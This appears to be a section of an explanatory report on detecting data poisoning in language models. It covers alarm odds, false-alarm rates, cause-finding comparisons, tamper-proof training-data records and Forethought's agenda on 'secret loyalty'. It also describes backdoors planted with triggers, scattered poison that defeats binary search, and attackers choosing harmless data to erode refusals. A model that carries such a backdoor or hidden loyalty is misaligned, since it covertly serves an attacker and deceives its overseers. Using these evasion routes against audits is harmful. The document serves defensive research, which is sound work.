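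The effect of a second test is easier to calculate with odds. Before any test, the odds of poisoning are 1 to 999. An alarm is about 49 times as likely from a poisoned update as from a clean one (0.982 ÷ 0.020), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 20. An alarm from a second, independent test with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 49 again, to 2.4 to 1, which is a 71 percent probability of poisoning. However, requiring both alarms doubles the share of poisoned updates missed, from 1.8 to 3.6 percent.

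That calculation holds only if the second test makes its mistakes on different updates. If it also flags half of the clean updates that the first test flagged, its alarm only doubles the odds that an update is poisoned, and about 9 percent of the updates that both tests flag are poisoned.

| Poisoned updates | Real alarms, one test | Real alarms, two independent tests | Real alarms, two overlapping tests |
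|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 96% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% | 71% | 8.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 19% | 1.0% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality.

One harmless change can set off several tests on the same model, so their results usually overlap. Cao and colleagues trained small classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original models' activations, then applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions. At the last token before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation, compared with 87 percent where refusals had held. Versions whose compliance rose more tended to keep less separation, with a rank correlation of −0.87. A tester who used this measurement to check alarms raised by a drop in refusals would therefore confirm most of the false ones too.

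The classifiers worked as well as ever at the last token of the request in all 138 versions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly attributes lost refusals to a mechanism on the output side of the model. However, a monitor can't use this pattern to identify poisoning. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on compliant answers to harmful requests also left the reading at the request almost unchanged.

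The assumed false-alarm rate of 2 percent may also be optimistic. A monitor that flagged every model whose compliance had risen by 10 points would have flagged 61 percent of these harmless fine-tunes. If one update in 1,000 were poisoned, that rate would produce about 600 false alarms for each real one. These results show that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on what the clean updates contain, although the 138 versions weren't a representative sample of commercial updates.

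A scan of the training data is more likely to be independent of a behavioural test, because a random seed or a rounding error can change the model without changing the data.

### Finding the cause after an alarm

A developer can start with comparisons that need no training. Each one changes a single part of the system and holds the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| System prompt | New weights with the old prompt and the new one |
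| Safety filter | Old and new filters on the same stored text |
| Compression | Compressed and uncompressed copies of the new weights |
| Servers | The same weights on old and new machines |
| Training | Old and new weights, uncompressed, with everything else the same |

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have had the same effect as compression. Random errors as large as the rounding errors changed behaviour by close to zero on average, while reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore came from the specific pattern of rounding.

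If the change comes from training, the next step is to compare the model with matched controls, and one control is rarely enough. A typical spread of 5 points among three runs implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the gap between the model and a single control would have to exceed about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A control also needs data that the developer trusts. If the developer suspects one batch, they can replace it with trusted examples of the same kind and retrain, which keeps the amount of training the same. If they don't suspect a particular batch, they can use binary search. If the poison is in one of 64 batches, six rounds of retraining will find it, although each round needs several runs to average out the effect of the random seed. This is practical for fine-tuning but hardly ever for pre-training.

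Searching for the poison by splitting the training data in half fails if the poisoned documents are scattered. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor whatever the size of the training set. If an attacker spread 500 such documents evenly, each half of the data would still contain enough to plant one.

Tracing a behaviour back to particular training examples takes less work, but the examples have to resemble the behaviour, and those in *Phantom Transfer* did not. Anthropic has published the transcript of an AI agent auditing a model in this way. The agent documented the model's odd behaviours, searched the training data for their source for about five turns, and later tested other explanations for nearly 90.

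All of this assumes that the developer still has the data the model was trained on. An insider could add poisoned examples, train the model and then delete the examples. Retraining on the remaining data would not reproduce the change, and the developer might attribute it to chance. A tamper-proof record of the training data prevents this mistake. For example, the training system could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of every batch as it is used, and store the fingerprints where the people running the training can't alter them. If someone later edited a batch, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The record doesn't show that the data is harmless, since poison collected from the web would be recorded like any other text. It also has to be complete, or it will mislead investigators as Grok's published prompts misled Willison.

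### Forethought's research agenda

Tamper-proof records are central to *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought. It mainly addresses secret loyalty, where someone poisons a powerful model so that it covertly advances their interests and passes the same loyalty on to models it helps build. The loyalty might be active all the time or only after the model receives a password.

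The note sorts research by the security measures that AI companies might adopt:

| | Prevent secret replacement of the deployed model | Audit the trained model | Record all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Forethought suspects that leading companies are currently at Plan C, where an attacker could swap in a different model instead of poisoning one. It would give about 55 percent of additional research effort to Plan B, 40 percent to Plan A and 5 percent to Plan C. Plan B gets the most because companies would probably rely on it if superhuman AI arrived within a few years, but Forethought expects audits without data records to be insufficient in the end.

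The proposed experiments set an attacking team against a defending one. The defenders first keep their methods unchanged while the attackers gain more and more power, such as the ability to test their poison against the defence or read the model's weights midway through training. Once the attackers succeed, their attack stays the same while the defenders improve their methods.

The agenda assumes, without testing, that these attacks become catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research, and that companies will more likely than not be recording all their training data by then. Its claim that audits using only a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty today is also a guess. The automated auditor Petri failed in *Phantom Transfer*, which gives some reason to doubt that claim, though the poison there was a simple preference and not a hidden plan.

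Forethought asks whether defences can work without raising false positives, but its experiments concentrate on poisoned models. Adding many clean updates, including some that accidentally weaken refusals, would test whether the defenders could tell poisoning from an ordinary update.

### A reason to investigate, or a signature of poisoning?

This evidence may mean that behavioural drift is a useful alarm even if most alarms are false. In the example, an alarm raises the probability of poisoning from 0.1 to 4.7 percent. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, a developer with five major updates a year, as GPT-4o had, would get about one false alarm a decade and could investigate it thoroughly. Many false alarms would also reveal something worth fixing, because a model that has lost its refusals is dangerous whether or not anyone intended it. The argument is weaker for a developer who releases 1,750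 versions a year, because the same monitor would raise about 35 false alarms annually.

The opposing view is that drift is too unspecific to count as a signature of poisoning. Kaplan calls internal readings "sensitive but not specific", partly because training on correct advice moved them too. Behavioural evidence has the same weakness, and a monitor without the trigger could even flag a harmless update and pass a poisoned one. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo using 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 refusals without it. The backdoored model gave highly harmful answers 63.3 percent of the time with the trigger but only 4.2 percent without it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on harmless Alpaca data instead, the rate was 31.8 percent.

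The two readings conflict only if someone treats the alarm as proof of poisoning. Drift that persists with the old system prompt and uncompressed weights, and after comparison with several matched controls, justifies searching the training data, but an accusation of poisoning needs evidence from the data or from whoever handled it.

In one case, even a perfect measurement of the model would not reveal whether it was poisoned. Qi and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose the harmless datasets that weaken refusals most. The resulting model could be identical to one that a customer had damaged by accident, and a monitor could tell them apart only from a record of who chose the data and why.
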